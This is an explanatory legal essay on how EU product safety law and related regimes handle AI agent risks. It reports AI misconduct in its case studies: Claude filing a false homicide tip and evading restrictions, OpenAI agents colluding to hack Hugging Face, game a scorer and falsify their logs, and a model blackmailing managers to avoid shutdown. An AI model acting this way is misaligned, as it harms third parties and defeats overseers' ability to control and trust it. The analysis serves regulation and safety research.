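# How Product Safety, Fundamental Rights, Licensing and Liability Law Determine Which AI Risks Regulators Can See

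## Legal paradigms and what makes a risk visible to a regulator

AI regulation is the body of law that governs how companies and public authorities develop, sell and use artificial intelligence. Legislators and judges usually start from rules they already have, such as those on unsafe goods or compensation for accidents, and extend them to AI. The best-known example is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Kaminski and Selbst (2026), in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, call it the first omnibus AI regulation in the world, but its core comes from the product safety regime that Europe uses for elevators and toys. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) maps the Act together with eight other EU instruments, on matters from data protection to product liability, that can bind the same company at the same time.

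A legal paradigm is a body of law with its own regulated object, recognised harms, duty-holders, moment of scrutiny and remedies. Here, a risk is visible to a regulator when the paradigm lets the regulator name the risk, demand information about it and assign it to someone. An official may read about a danger in the newspaper and still have no legal category for it. AI governance relies mainly on four paradigms: product safety, fundamental rights, licensing and liability law.

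Product safety law governs things, such as toasters. A manufacturer has to check a toaster against technical requirements before it goes on sale, and the authorities can order toasters off the shelves if they start catching fire. The law is based on the assumption that people will have toasters and that a few will fail.

Fundamental rights law governs power over people, especially the power of the state. Police who search a house without lawful grounds violate the resident's rights even if they break nothing and find nothing. A court will ask what justification they had, and the amount of damage is secondary.

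Professional licensing governs practitioners. A surgeon may not operate until a licensing body admits them, and the licence sets a scope of practice, meaning the tasks the surgeon may perform and under what supervision.

Liability law applies after harm has occurred. When a driver hits a pedestrian, a court decides whether the driver must pay, typically by asking whether they drove carelessly and whether that caused the injury. If the driver acted recklessly or on purpose, a prosecutor may also bring a criminal case.

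### The law as a lens

Legislators' choice among these paradigms determines much of what regulators will later notice. In *The EU AI Act*, Almada and Petit (2025) use three classic themes to explain why the Act, which combines product safety with fundamental rights, runs into difficulty: the "regulatory lens", the pacing problem (technology moves faster than legislation) and institutional path dependence (institutions keep their early habits). An earlier version of the article (Almada and Petit, 2022) listed "a mismatch between means and ends" instead of the regulatory lens. The change matters a little because every law has a lens, while a mismatch is something better drafting might fix.

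Kaminski (2023), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, develops this idea for one lens, the treatment of harm as risk. Kaminski's premise is that lawmakers give a technology a legal meaning when they decide what sort of thing it is, and later decisions follow from that meaning. Kaminski and Selbst apply the method to the AI Act by asking which object, values and institutions its drafters borrowed. The drafters chose to regulate a product, though they could have regulated bureaucratic decision-making instead. They borrowed the values of product safety, where the power to recall goods after sale implies that some harm is acceptable. They gave enforcement mostly to market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police goods on sale. In plans from 2024, Finland chose its transport and communications agency as the single point of contact and Italy chose its national cybersecurity agency,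 while Luxembourg and Malta turned to their data protection authorities. Inspectors from these agencies would bring very different training to the same recruitment software.

Courts usually think of harm as something that has already happened to a particular person, whereas risk concerns what may happen to a population in the future. The simplest formula for risk is R = p × L, where p is the probability of an event and L is the resulting loss. Under this formula, a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing €1 million counts the same as a certain loss of €1,000, and there is no term for who bears the loss or whether they agreed to it. Kaminski adds that risk usually involves unclear causation and an element of choice, since people avoid dangers but take risks for the sake of benefits.

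The AI Act similarly defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, without specifying how to combine them (European Commission, *Article 3*). *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) questions whether that definition is compatible with harms to fundamental rights at all, and concludes that only some methods of quantifying risk are compatible with protecting those rights.

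Treating harms as risks brings what Kaminski calls "policy baggage", the tools and problems that risk regulation acquired in fields such as environmental law. Part of this baggage is a tendency to assume that people will use the technology and that the task is to fix it first. Kaminski calls this tendency "techno-correctionist", a term borrowed from Jessica Eaglin. Risk regulators also tend to focus on harms they can quantify, so an assessment may include losses from identity theft but omit injuries to dignity or autonomy, which leave no measurable loss. Risk regulation handles rare catastrophes badly because complex systems produce many tiny failures and a few enormous ones, and nobody can predict what the enormous ones will be.

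A policy choice can also look scientific when it is expressed as a number. For example, when American regulators had to judge carcinogens in food from animal studies, they settled on a factor of one hundred to convert the results to humans. Risk regulation also often does not compensate the people it fails to protect. Without lawsuits from those people, regulators lose a source of correction, because decided cases show where the rules went wrong. Regulators can try to revise the rules continually instead, but this gives the regulated industry many chances to influence the revisions.

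How far this applies to AI is partly a matter of judgement, because much of Kaminski's evidence comes from older fields and the AI Act was still a draft in 2023. Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation*, a short summary of Kaminski's argument, also lists good reasons why lawmakers chose risk regulation: AI harms tend to be systemic, to occur at scale and to be hard to trace to a cause, and often they have not happened yet. The same features make lawsuits difficult. Kaminski therefore wants to add individual rights and liability to risk regulation rather than abandon it.

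Nor is risk regulation a single thing. Kaminski distinguishes four models, without claiming that the list is complete:

- **Quantitative assessment** grew up in American agencies between the 1960s and the 1980s. Officials measure a hazard and typically weigh costs against benefits before they regulate it.
- **Democratic oversight** has its model in the US National Environmental Policy Act, which requires a published assessment of a project's environmental impact before work begins, so that the public can argue about it.
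- **Allocation of enforcement by risk** spread from Britain after the Hampton Report of 2005. A regulator scores firms or activities as high, medium or low risk and sends inspectors accordingly. Kaminski counts the draft AI Act as a descendant.
- **Enterprise risk management** takes place inside the company, as a continuing cycle of analysis and repair that the state may encourage. The AI framework from NIST, the US standards institute, belongs here.

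The important difference for visibility is who gets the information. Under the environmental statute it is the public, under the British model it is mainly a regulator, and under enterprise risk management it is perhaps nobody outside the firm. All three can involve a document titled "impact assessment". Kaminski expected companies to keep to themselves much of what they learned under AI risk regulation. Defenders of the internal model reply that employees will look less hard for problems if the company must publish what they find.

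Lawmakers can broaden the range of risks a law covers after they have chosen its legal paradigm. The first draft of the EU's AI Act took a product safety approach, which shaped what it left out. In 2021 the EU's two main data protection bodies complained that the draft nowhere mentioned the individuals whom AI systems affect, and called the omission a "blind spot". Political pressure led to part of this gap being filled. As Kaminski and Selbst recount, legislators then added a right to an explanation of certain decisions and a duty on some organisations to assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use.

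### Five questions for any body of law

Five questions make it possible to compare laws as different as these: what does the law regulate, which harms count, when must someone hand over information, who is answerable, and what can the authority then do? The answers for the four everyday cases are roughly as follows.

| | Toaster (product safety) | Police search (fundamental rights) | Surgeon (licensing) | Car crash (liability) |
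|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Regulated object** | A product on the market | An exercise of public power | A person's permission to practise | Conduct that injured someone |
| **Harms that count** | Injury, danger to health, damage to property | Violation of a right, with or without measurable loss | Incompetent or dishonest practice | Loss that a claimant can prove and trace to the defendant |
| **Moment of information** | Before sale, and again when defects appear | When police seek a warrant, and when someone challenges the search | At admission, at renewal and after complaints | After the crash, mostly through litigation |
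| **Who must answer** | The manufacturer, then importers and sellers | The police and the state | The surgeon | The driver, often through an insurer |
| **Powers** | Ban, withdrawal, recall, fine | Refusal of the warrant; in some systems, exclusion of evidence or damages | Conditions, suspension, loss of licence | Damages, or punishment in a criminal case |

The first question is what the law regulates, because the other four arise only for things it covers. In *Beyond Tools and Persons*, Ning and Ding (2026) criticize the AI Act for classifying systems by what they do rather than what kind of entity they are, which puts a robot companion comforting a grieving child in the same "limited risk" tier as an algorithm that recommends videos. They would go as far as granting some future machines qualified legal personhood. One can reject that proposal and still accept their observation that attachment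 to a machine is hard to record under a scheme with no category for it.

The list of recognised harms also limits which risks a regulator sees. Under the AI Act, a "serious incident" is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. If an AI system gets round a restriction without causing any of these outcomes, the event is not a serious incident, even though the developer might want to know about it.

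Regulators' powers deserve as much attention as legal definitions. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that the Act's most demanding duties are those an auditor can check, such as technical documentation and quality systems, and that the Act is enforced through market surveillance and standards rather than by an authority that can refuse deployment. This description fits the large class of systems that the Act permits on conditions better than it fits the whole Act, which also bans a much shorter list of practices outright.

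### Models, systems and agents

Asking what a law regulates in AI, and who must answer for it, requires three terms. A model is the trained network. A system is the product that someone builds around a model, with an interface and often with tools and memory. An AI agent is a system that plans a series of actions and carries them out using tools, with little human involvement along the way. For example, a customer service agent might read a complaint, retrieve the order history, issue a refund and schedule a callback.

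The AI Act does not define "agent". Nannini and colleagues regard the omission as deliberate, since the legislators wanted to regulate AI systems whatever their architecture. They describe an agent as a system that breaks a goal into sub-tasks, calls external tools, carries out intermediate steps without approval for each, changes things in the outside world, and adjusts its plan in light of the results. Such an agent meets the Act's definition of an AI system, which covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs, have varying autonomy, and may adapt after deployment. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) agrees for most agents, and quotes the Commission's reasoning that an agent contains at least a general-purpose model and will usually have an interface, which makes it a system.

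Under EU law, a provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than purely personal activity. One company can be both. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the definition of deployer does not limit the type of use, so a developer running its own system in-house could qualify as a deployer.

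When one firm builds an agent on another firm's general-purpose model, the model and the agent are separate regulated objects with different providers, and the hospital or bank that uses the agent may also have duties. *Mind The Gap* (2026) argues that the division of roles collapses in such cases. Its example is a deployer that takes a freely available model, wraps it in software that lets it act in a loop and connects it to a live database. But on a plain reading of the Act, this firm is both provider and deployer, because it has developed a new system for its own use. The harder part of the objection still stands, because a regulator can know who provided each object without knowing whether a bad action came from the model, the loop or the database access.

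### Three ways to miss a risk

A regulator can fail to deal with a risk because no legal category covers it, because information about it arrives too late, or because nobody has the power to act on it. It helps to distinguish these failures because they have different remedies.

According to a 2011 article by Daniel Farber, which Kaminski cites, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to consider terrorist attacks in its risk analysis because it could not quantify them. Its staff surely knew about the threat, but the method could not include a danger without a probability, so more staff would not have changed the analysis. Mentioning a risk in a statute is therefore not enough to make it visible if officials must then assess it by a method that leaves it out.

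The law can also recognise a harm but act on it too late. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), which involved people whose files a credit reporting agency had kept inaccurately, the US Supreme Court held that a mere risk of future harm did not entitle someone to sue for damages in federal court. The injury was legally recognised and there was an identifiable defendant, but those people could not bring such a claim until the errors had done damage. The remedy in such a case is an earlier duty to report or an earlier right to complain, and the definition of the harm can stay the same.

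Regulators can also know about a risk without being able, or required, to prevent it. A common criticism of the American environmental impact statement is that it requires only disclosure. Officials may learn in detail what a project will do to a river, publish their findings, and let the project go ahead, because the statute does not require them to refuse it. The same problem arises when an authority has the power to give an order but the law identifies nobody who must obey it.

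The absence of a legal category for a risk is the strongest evidence that the choice of paradigm limits what regulators see, since neither a larger budget nor a more candid company can supply one. Late information and weak action are harder to interpret. A regulator may learn of a risk late because the statute requires a report only after an accident, because the company withheld the report, or because an understaffed office left it unread. Distinguishing these causes requires asking what a well-staffed and well-informed authority could lawfully have done, and when.

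## The three risks and two test cases

AI agents create three risks that fit awkwardly into product safety, fundamental rights, licensing and liability laws, which were written for ordinary products and people. An agent may reach its goal by means that nobody wanted, gain new abilities after release, or cause damage through a series of steps that each look harmless. These risks need narrow definitions because each resembles an older problem that existing law already covers, such as misuse by a person, an ordinary malfunction or a single biased decision.

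### Goal-directed misbehaviour

Goal-directed misbehaviour occurs when a system pursues an objective by means that its developer and user did not intend and would not accept. The objective may be good, but the system is competent enough to find a way to achieve it that the user would have forbidden, had they thought of it.

In misuse, a person wants the bad outcome, like a thief who asks an agent to help rob a bank. In a malfunction, the system fails at its task. *Regulating AI Agents* gives an example from 2025, when the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude did the job badly, selling metal cubes below cost and giving steep discounts to employees who asked for them. A biased output, such as a low score for a job applicant with a foreign name, is a fault in one answer and involves no plan.

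Recent examples come mostly from the developers' own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four types of case, some on US government websites. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms it should not have, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got round limits on its own web tool. Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence". According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given.

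The best-known case in the report fits that description less well. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, it submitted a tip claiming to recall someone "matching the description" near the scene, though the page contained no description. Anthropic told the police about the tip in October, and they found it in their records, marked as spam.

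Nothing blocked Claude in this case, and it broke no explicit rule. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had forbidden the model to sign in to sites, open accounts, give out personal data, buy things or send anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. Any list of prohibitions will have gaps, so the definition depends on what the developer would accept, not on what it had prohibited. The drawback is that someone has to work out after the event what the developer would have accepted, and the developer has an interest in the answer.

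Anthropic considers the real-world impact of these cases minimal, and has turned off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour. More serious cases occurred when the UK's AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity test on Claude Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

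Misbehaviour can be hard to distinguish from malfunction. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The instructions said the exercise was a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured it and the connection was real. If a model attacks a company because its instructions describe the company as imaginary, much of the fault lies with the people who set up the test. If the model continues despite good evidence that the company is real, it is misbehaving. Telling these apart requires the transcripts, and even the developer may take a long time to find the right ones. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four incidents, which dated from January. Anthropic found it only after locating more transcripts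 in August.

### Post-deployment change

Post-deployment change is a change in a system's capabilities or behavior after release, through updates, new tools, memory or learning. It differs from a hidden defect, which is present at the time of sale and might have been found by a better test. If an agent acquires a capability six months after sale, even a perfect test of the original product would have missed it. Post-deployment change also differs from a new kind of misuse, in which a user finds a harmful use for an unchanged system.

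*Regulating AI Agents* argues that the EU's AI Act tacitly assumes that a system's risks stay fairly stable after deployment. One reason to doubt this assumption is that a model's behaviour depends heavily on the software and instructions it runs with. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI's finding that its models' tendency to compromise computer infrastructure "can drop over 100x" when they run with ChatGPT's software and standing instructions, although the trained network is the same. This is OpenAI's own measurement, and "can" suggests that the typical drop is smaller. Still, if software and instructions make a model that much safer, removing them or connecting the model to something else could make it more dangerous, even if the model itself doesn't change.

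A test in one place may be a poor guide to how a system will perform in another, even when only the customers change. Anthropic repeated its vending machine experiment with better models and a second agent as "CEO", and the results in its own offices improved substantially. At the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish. This case falls outside the definition of post-deployment change used here, because nobody had altered the system and it had not learned anything new.

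### Multi-step harm

Multi-step harm comes from a sequence of actions, none of which need be harmful or unlawful alone. An inspector can examine a single biased output, but each output in a harmful sequence may pass inspection, and no component has to malfunction. When a criminal splits a harmful job into innocent-looking requests, at least one person knows the whole plan, whereas with agents there may be no one who does.

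*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence, from tests of whether a model that behaves well alone still does so in a team of copies of itself. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 per patient and discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

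No program could meet both goals. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people. Even with perfect choices, the average cost would be (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445. So the agents had to decide how far to sacrifice one goal for the other. The researchers compared the decisions of a single agent with those of a team in which a manager agent divided the work among eight programmer agents.

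Teams usually produced less safe programs than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On another task, a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others ranged from 12 to 17. On a third set of tasks, writing consulting proposals, the gap was clear for Opus 4.1 and smaller for most other models. A good result on one task is therefore weak evidence about the next, and a test of the model alone does not predict how a team will behave.

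To find out why, the researchers had an AI model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it harmed patients, and tried to fix it. Agents in teams did these things less often. They tended to keep to their own part of the program, and when they saw a problem they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to someone else. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. On the sepsis task, the three behaviours accounted for 84% of the difference between teams and single agents. On the recommender, they consistently explained part of the difference for only one model, so diffusion of responsibility is probably not the only cause.

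Having the agents review one another's work and talk in a group chat did not reliably help. The most dependable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole program's safety, with the power to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work.

The study covers only Anthropic's models, and the researchers deliberately made two goals conflict in the software tasks. In real projects, agents may be able to meet both. But how the harm arises matters most to a regulator. A programmer agent that finishes its own module as instructed has done nothing wrong, yet the finished program may still send patients with sepsis home.

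### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets, though nobody at OpenAI had told them to. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can find and exploit weaknesses in software, and OpenAI had disabled some safeguards to measure their full ability. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) attributes roughly 5% of the activity to another model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

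OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report OpenAI published with it on 26 August describe the following sequence of events.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note on an internal server asking other agents for a missing file. |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using the resulting message board, and some forbidden internet access. |
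| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the message board. They advise that the test need not stop. |
| 4–7 July | Heavy agent activity brings down the server. OpenAI takes it offline, makes repairs and resumes testing. |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board. |
| 10 July | An agent finds Hugging Face users' credentials on the public internet and shares them. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems. |
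| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who is behind it. |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI leads to the discovery of agents inside its own research systems. |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects this activity to Hugging Face, informs the company and makes a public statement. |

Hugging Face discovered the attack, and OpenAI identified whose agents had carried it out. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's own AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion. According to the law firm HSF Kramer's summary of the public record as of 23 July, OpenAI stated that it became aware of the issue only after this disclosure. The August reports are consistent with this statement about the attack itself, but they show that OpenAI staff had already seen some of the behaviour behind it. Staff had come across the message board in both May and June,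 but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about it.

The best figures on the agents come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

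Earlier accounts gave very different numbers, partly because they counted different things. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), people had believed that one or two agents were responsible until METR published its figure. Hugging Face's count of more than 17,000 events is compatible with 700 agents because it counts individual actions in the attack log. The intrusion lasted about two and a half days, according to California. The *Examiner* described a six-day attack, but that is roughly how long METR followed the message board. California sued OpenAI over the intrusion in November, alleging that the company disclosed only some of the incidents it had acknowledged to investigators (Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026).

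Accounts of the motive also changed. OpenAI first said that the agents expected to find the test's solutions on Hugging Face. METR concluded from the agents' messages and written reasoning that most were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many had been given tasks that were impossible by mistake. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks mentioned on the message board were among these. The agents had quickly worked out how to produce the required answers by cheating, but believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack gained them nothing. OpenAI still describes looking up solutions as a main motive. The two explanations overlap, since some agents did want particular answers, and under both, the agents aimed to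 pass the test.

The agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI first said that the agents had breached the production database. SOC Prime's *Hugging Face Breach* reports Hugging Face's correction that they had instead reached an internal database containing five datasets, apparently of challenges and solutions from ExploitGym and a related test. Some summaries mention only these datasets because they were the customer content involved. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that the agents had also entered systems belonging to others, including a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs.

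METR's findings cover only 7 to 13 July, OpenAI could redact them, and METR relied heavily on AI agents that it calls "often-unreliable" to analyse the transcripts. The transcripts were not entirely trustworthy either, because the agents they documented had experimented with falsifying the record of their own actions. These agents had succeeded, on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated. An authority that depends on a company's logs would have to allow for such falsification.

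The attack is a clear case of goal-directed misbehaviour. OpenAI wanted the agents to do well on the test but would never have accepted them breaking into another company to do it. Some agents noted the problem in their reasoning. One wrote that it "should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

This case is a less pure example of multi-step harm, because entering another company's servers without permission is objectionable by itself. Still, asking for a missing file hurts nobody, and the agents achieved together what they could not have achieved separately. The case does not strictly show post-deployment change, since the main model had never been released, but the agents did acquire new access, information and goals while they were running, which is at least closely related. A case that shows all three risks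 more plainly has to be invented.

### A hypothetical clinic

Suppose a clinic uses an AI agent to schedule appointments and tells it to reduce missed appointments. Patients miss 120 out of 1,000, or 12%. At first the agent has access only to the calendar, so it sends reminders and offers to move appointments. Then an update from the supplier gives it access to patient records. The agent identifies a group of patients who often miss appointments and stops offering them slots. Most of these patients are disabled, and they may miss appointments because they depend on unreliable transport or have conditions that flare up without warning.

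This group had accounted for 100 of the appointments and 60 of the misses.

| | Appointments | Missed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group, before the update | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Everyone else, before the update | 900 | 60 | 6.7% |
| All patients, before the update | 1,000 | 120 | 12% |
| All patients, after the update | 900 | 60 | 6.7% |

The missed-appointment rate has fallen from 12% to 6.7%, but the other patients miss exactly as many appointments as before. The clinic has also lost the 40 appointments that members of the group used to keep, so it now sees patients at 840 appointments instead of 880. A manager would notice this decline by tracking kept appointments, but would see only an improvement by tracking the missed rate.

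The goal-directed misbehaviour lies in how the agent met its target. The clinic wanted more patients to attend, but it would not have agreed to turn disabled people away. If the manager had known about the method and approved of it, a person would be discriminating with the help of a tool. The agent is not malfunctioning in the ordinary sense, because it is doing very well by the measure the clinic chose.

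The agent gains access to records through an update after deployment. An inspector who tested it before the update would have correctly found a harmless program for sending reminders. The update may leave the underlying model unchanged.

The multi-step harm comes from the same patients being refused every week. The agent reads a record, estimates whether the patient will come, and offers the slot to someone else. Clinics routinely read records, and each slot has to go to somebody. A patient told that nothing is available on Tuesday has no reason to suspect anything, and a reviewer checking that one reply would see a full calendar. Someone can detect the harm only by comparing many decisions across many patients and knowing which of those patients are disabled.

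## Product safety law and the intended purpose of an AI system

The EU regulates most goods through a common scheme called the New Legislative Framework, which dates from 2008. Nannini and colleagues count more than 70 regulations and directives in it, covering products from toys to pressure vessels. The AI Act's rules on high-risk AI systems are also part of the framework and use most of its vocabulary and procedures.

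For toys, for example, legislators set general essential requirements, such as that a toy must not choke a child. Standards bodies then write detailed technical standards, such as the minimum size of a loose part. A manufacturer that follows the standards has a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities treat the toy as lawful unless they can show otherwise. Before the toy goes on sale, the manufacturer must carry out a conformity assessment, either alone or, for riskier products, with an independent inspection firm called a notified body. The manufacturer then signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. No government office has to approve the toy, and market surveillance authorities usually become involved only once it is on sale.

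The AI Act applies the same steps to high-risk systems. Its essential requirements cover risk management, data, technical documentation, logging, information for deployers, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. In most cases the provider assesses its own system and registers it in an EU database before selling it. *Regulating AI Agents* lists the powers authorities have after that: full access to documentation and datasets, access to source code under certain conditions, unannounced inspections, and the right to take samples and reverse-engineer them. Authorities can also order a recall, impose fines, and ask an online service to cut off the interface through which customers reach the system.

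Most of this is not yet in operation. The Commission asked the European standards bodies for the necessary standards in 2023, and they missed two deadlines in 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard, on quality management. Partly because of this delay, legislators postponed the high-risk rules in the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with one of the purposes listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety legislation, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply will generally be exempt until someone changes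 their design significantly.

### Who decides what a system is for

The authorities have their strongest powers over high-risk systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose. The Act defines this as the use that the provider intends, as described in its instructions, advertising, statements and technical documentation. A system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. The first covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, where the product needs an assessment by an outside body, such as AI in a surgical robot. The second covers systems whose intended purpose is listed in Annex III, which spans eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice.

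The system is therefore classified before anyone looks at how it behaves. A program for sorting CVs is high-risk even if it works well, while a personal assistant that sends embarrassing emails to all its owner's contacts may not be. The provider makes the first decision, and can also exempt an Annex III system if it considers that the system poses no significant risk, for example because it only prepares material for a human assessment. An authority can overrule the provider, but only if it notices the system.

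Even a conscientious provider may find the decision difficult. *Regulating AI Agents* cites a 2023 study of 106 uses of AI in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of them. The study predates the final Act, so the figure may be lower today. But some questions remain open, such as whether a company that uses an agent for on-the-job training counts as an "educational or vocational training institution".

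Providers must also consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which by definition lies outside the intended purpose. This category fits goal-directed misbehaviour poorly, because the problem is how the agent carries out a permitted use. When the hypothetical clinic asks its agent to reduce missed appointments, it is using the product as the supplier intended.

### A competent system that pursues its goal wrongly

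*Regulating AI Agents* applies the high-risk requirements to an experiment in which Anthropic gave Claude access to a simulated company's emails and a broad goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness. When Claude learned from the emails that managers planned to shut it down, it reasoned that it could not pursue the goal offline and threatened to reveal personal information unless they cancelled the plan. Claude understood its task and was capable of doing it, so it is hard to identify a requirement that it failed.

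Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. Accuracy is easy to measure when there are right answers, as in recognising images. It is harder to measure for an agent that distributes scarce housing assistance, because the agent has to balance efficiency, fairness and local policy, and no single allocation is correct. Even where a measure exists, the technical standards describe metrics and methods but don't set a threshold at which a system is accurate enough to sell. Consistency usually means that accuracy and robustness stay stable over time, so the same problems apply to it.

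The clinic's agent would do well on both. Its supplier would probably report the rate of missed appointments, which fell and stayed low. That rate alone does not show whether the agent turned patients away or sent better reminders.

Robustness is more promising because it concerns how a system copes with changing conditions, but Article 15 treats it mainly as resistance to errors and faults, and suggests backups and fail-safe plans. For systems that keep learning, it focuses on biased outputs that feed back into later decisions. *Regulating AI Agents* concludes that pursuing goals in unintended ways is largely out of scope. That may be slightly too pessimistic, since a recital (part of the Act's explanatory preamble) says high-risk systems should be resilient to "harmful or otherwise undesirable behavior", and the unfinished standards could build on this phrase. But a recital creates no duty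 by itself, and the same sentence attributes such behaviour to limitations such as errors and unexpected situations. A backup system would not have prevented the blackmail, because no component had failed.

Article 9 fits much better. It requires the provider to identify and manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life, whether or not those risks show up in a performance metric. A provider could record that a scheduling agent with a target for missed appointments may avoid patients who tend to miss them. *Regulating AI Agents* objects that Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information, and so leaves out behaviour that nobody anticipated.

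This objection has become weaker since Anthropic and OpenAI published their accounts in 2026, because a provider can now hardly claim that it could not foresee an agent working around a restriction. Nannini and colleagues also recommend enforcing an agent's permissions outside the AI model, in software that the model cannot override. For the clinic, this could mean giving the scheduler no access to medical records. Such a design can limit the damage from a whole class of workarounds, even if the provider fails to predict the particular one an agent will use.

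The weakness of Article 9 is that the provider looks for the risks and then judges its own search. The provider's tests may also make a system look safer than it is. *Regulating AI Agents* cites research suggesting that agents sometimes follow instructions when they expect monitoring and behave differently when they don't.

Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, including by detecting "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", overriding their output and stopping them. This wording is broad enough to cover an agent pursuing its goal by bad means. In practice, the overseer has to understand what the agent is doing in time to stop it, and some actions, such as sending a confidential file, cannot be reversed. *Regulating AI Agents* adds that deployers have no clear duty to implement the complex oversight measures that providers specify.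 This gap may be narrower than the paper suggests, because deployers must follow the instructions for use and assign competent people to oversight.

A stop button is also of little use to someone who sees no reason to press it. Some OpenAI staff knew of the agents' message board before the attack on Hugging Face and saw no need to stop the test. A receptionist at the clinic would see a full calendar and improving figures, and so would have even less reason to intervene. The Act can therefore cover this risk, mainly through Article 9, but it depends on the provider thinking of it and the deployer recognising it.

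### Tests before release

The attack on Hugging Face happened during internal testing, and the Act exempts research, testing and development of an AI system or model before the provider puts it on the market or into service. This exemption is consistent with product safety law, which normally does not regulate a manufacturer's prototypes. OpenAI did not intend to release the main model involved, so the product rules would never have applied to it.

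The exemption does not cover "testing in real-world conditions". CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, describes this as temporarily testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. For high-risk systems, such testing requires a plan, registration, supervision by a market surveillance authority, and the informed consent of the people involved. This exception to the exemption would have been hard to apply to OpenAI's test, which was supposed to be isolated from the outside world. The agents reached real companies because the isolation failed, and nobody was testing a product on those companies.

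Anthropic's evaluations on live websites come closer to the exception, since the Philadelphia police page was real. But the special procedure exists only for high-risk systems, and CERRE finds no equivalent for other systems or for general-purpose models. It is also unclear when ordinary industry practices count as real-world testing. Developers publish unreleased models on comparison sites, quietly send some users' questions to a new version, and give selected customers private previews. A strict reading would burden routine development, while a lenient one would let a provider test on the public for months before any product rules applied.

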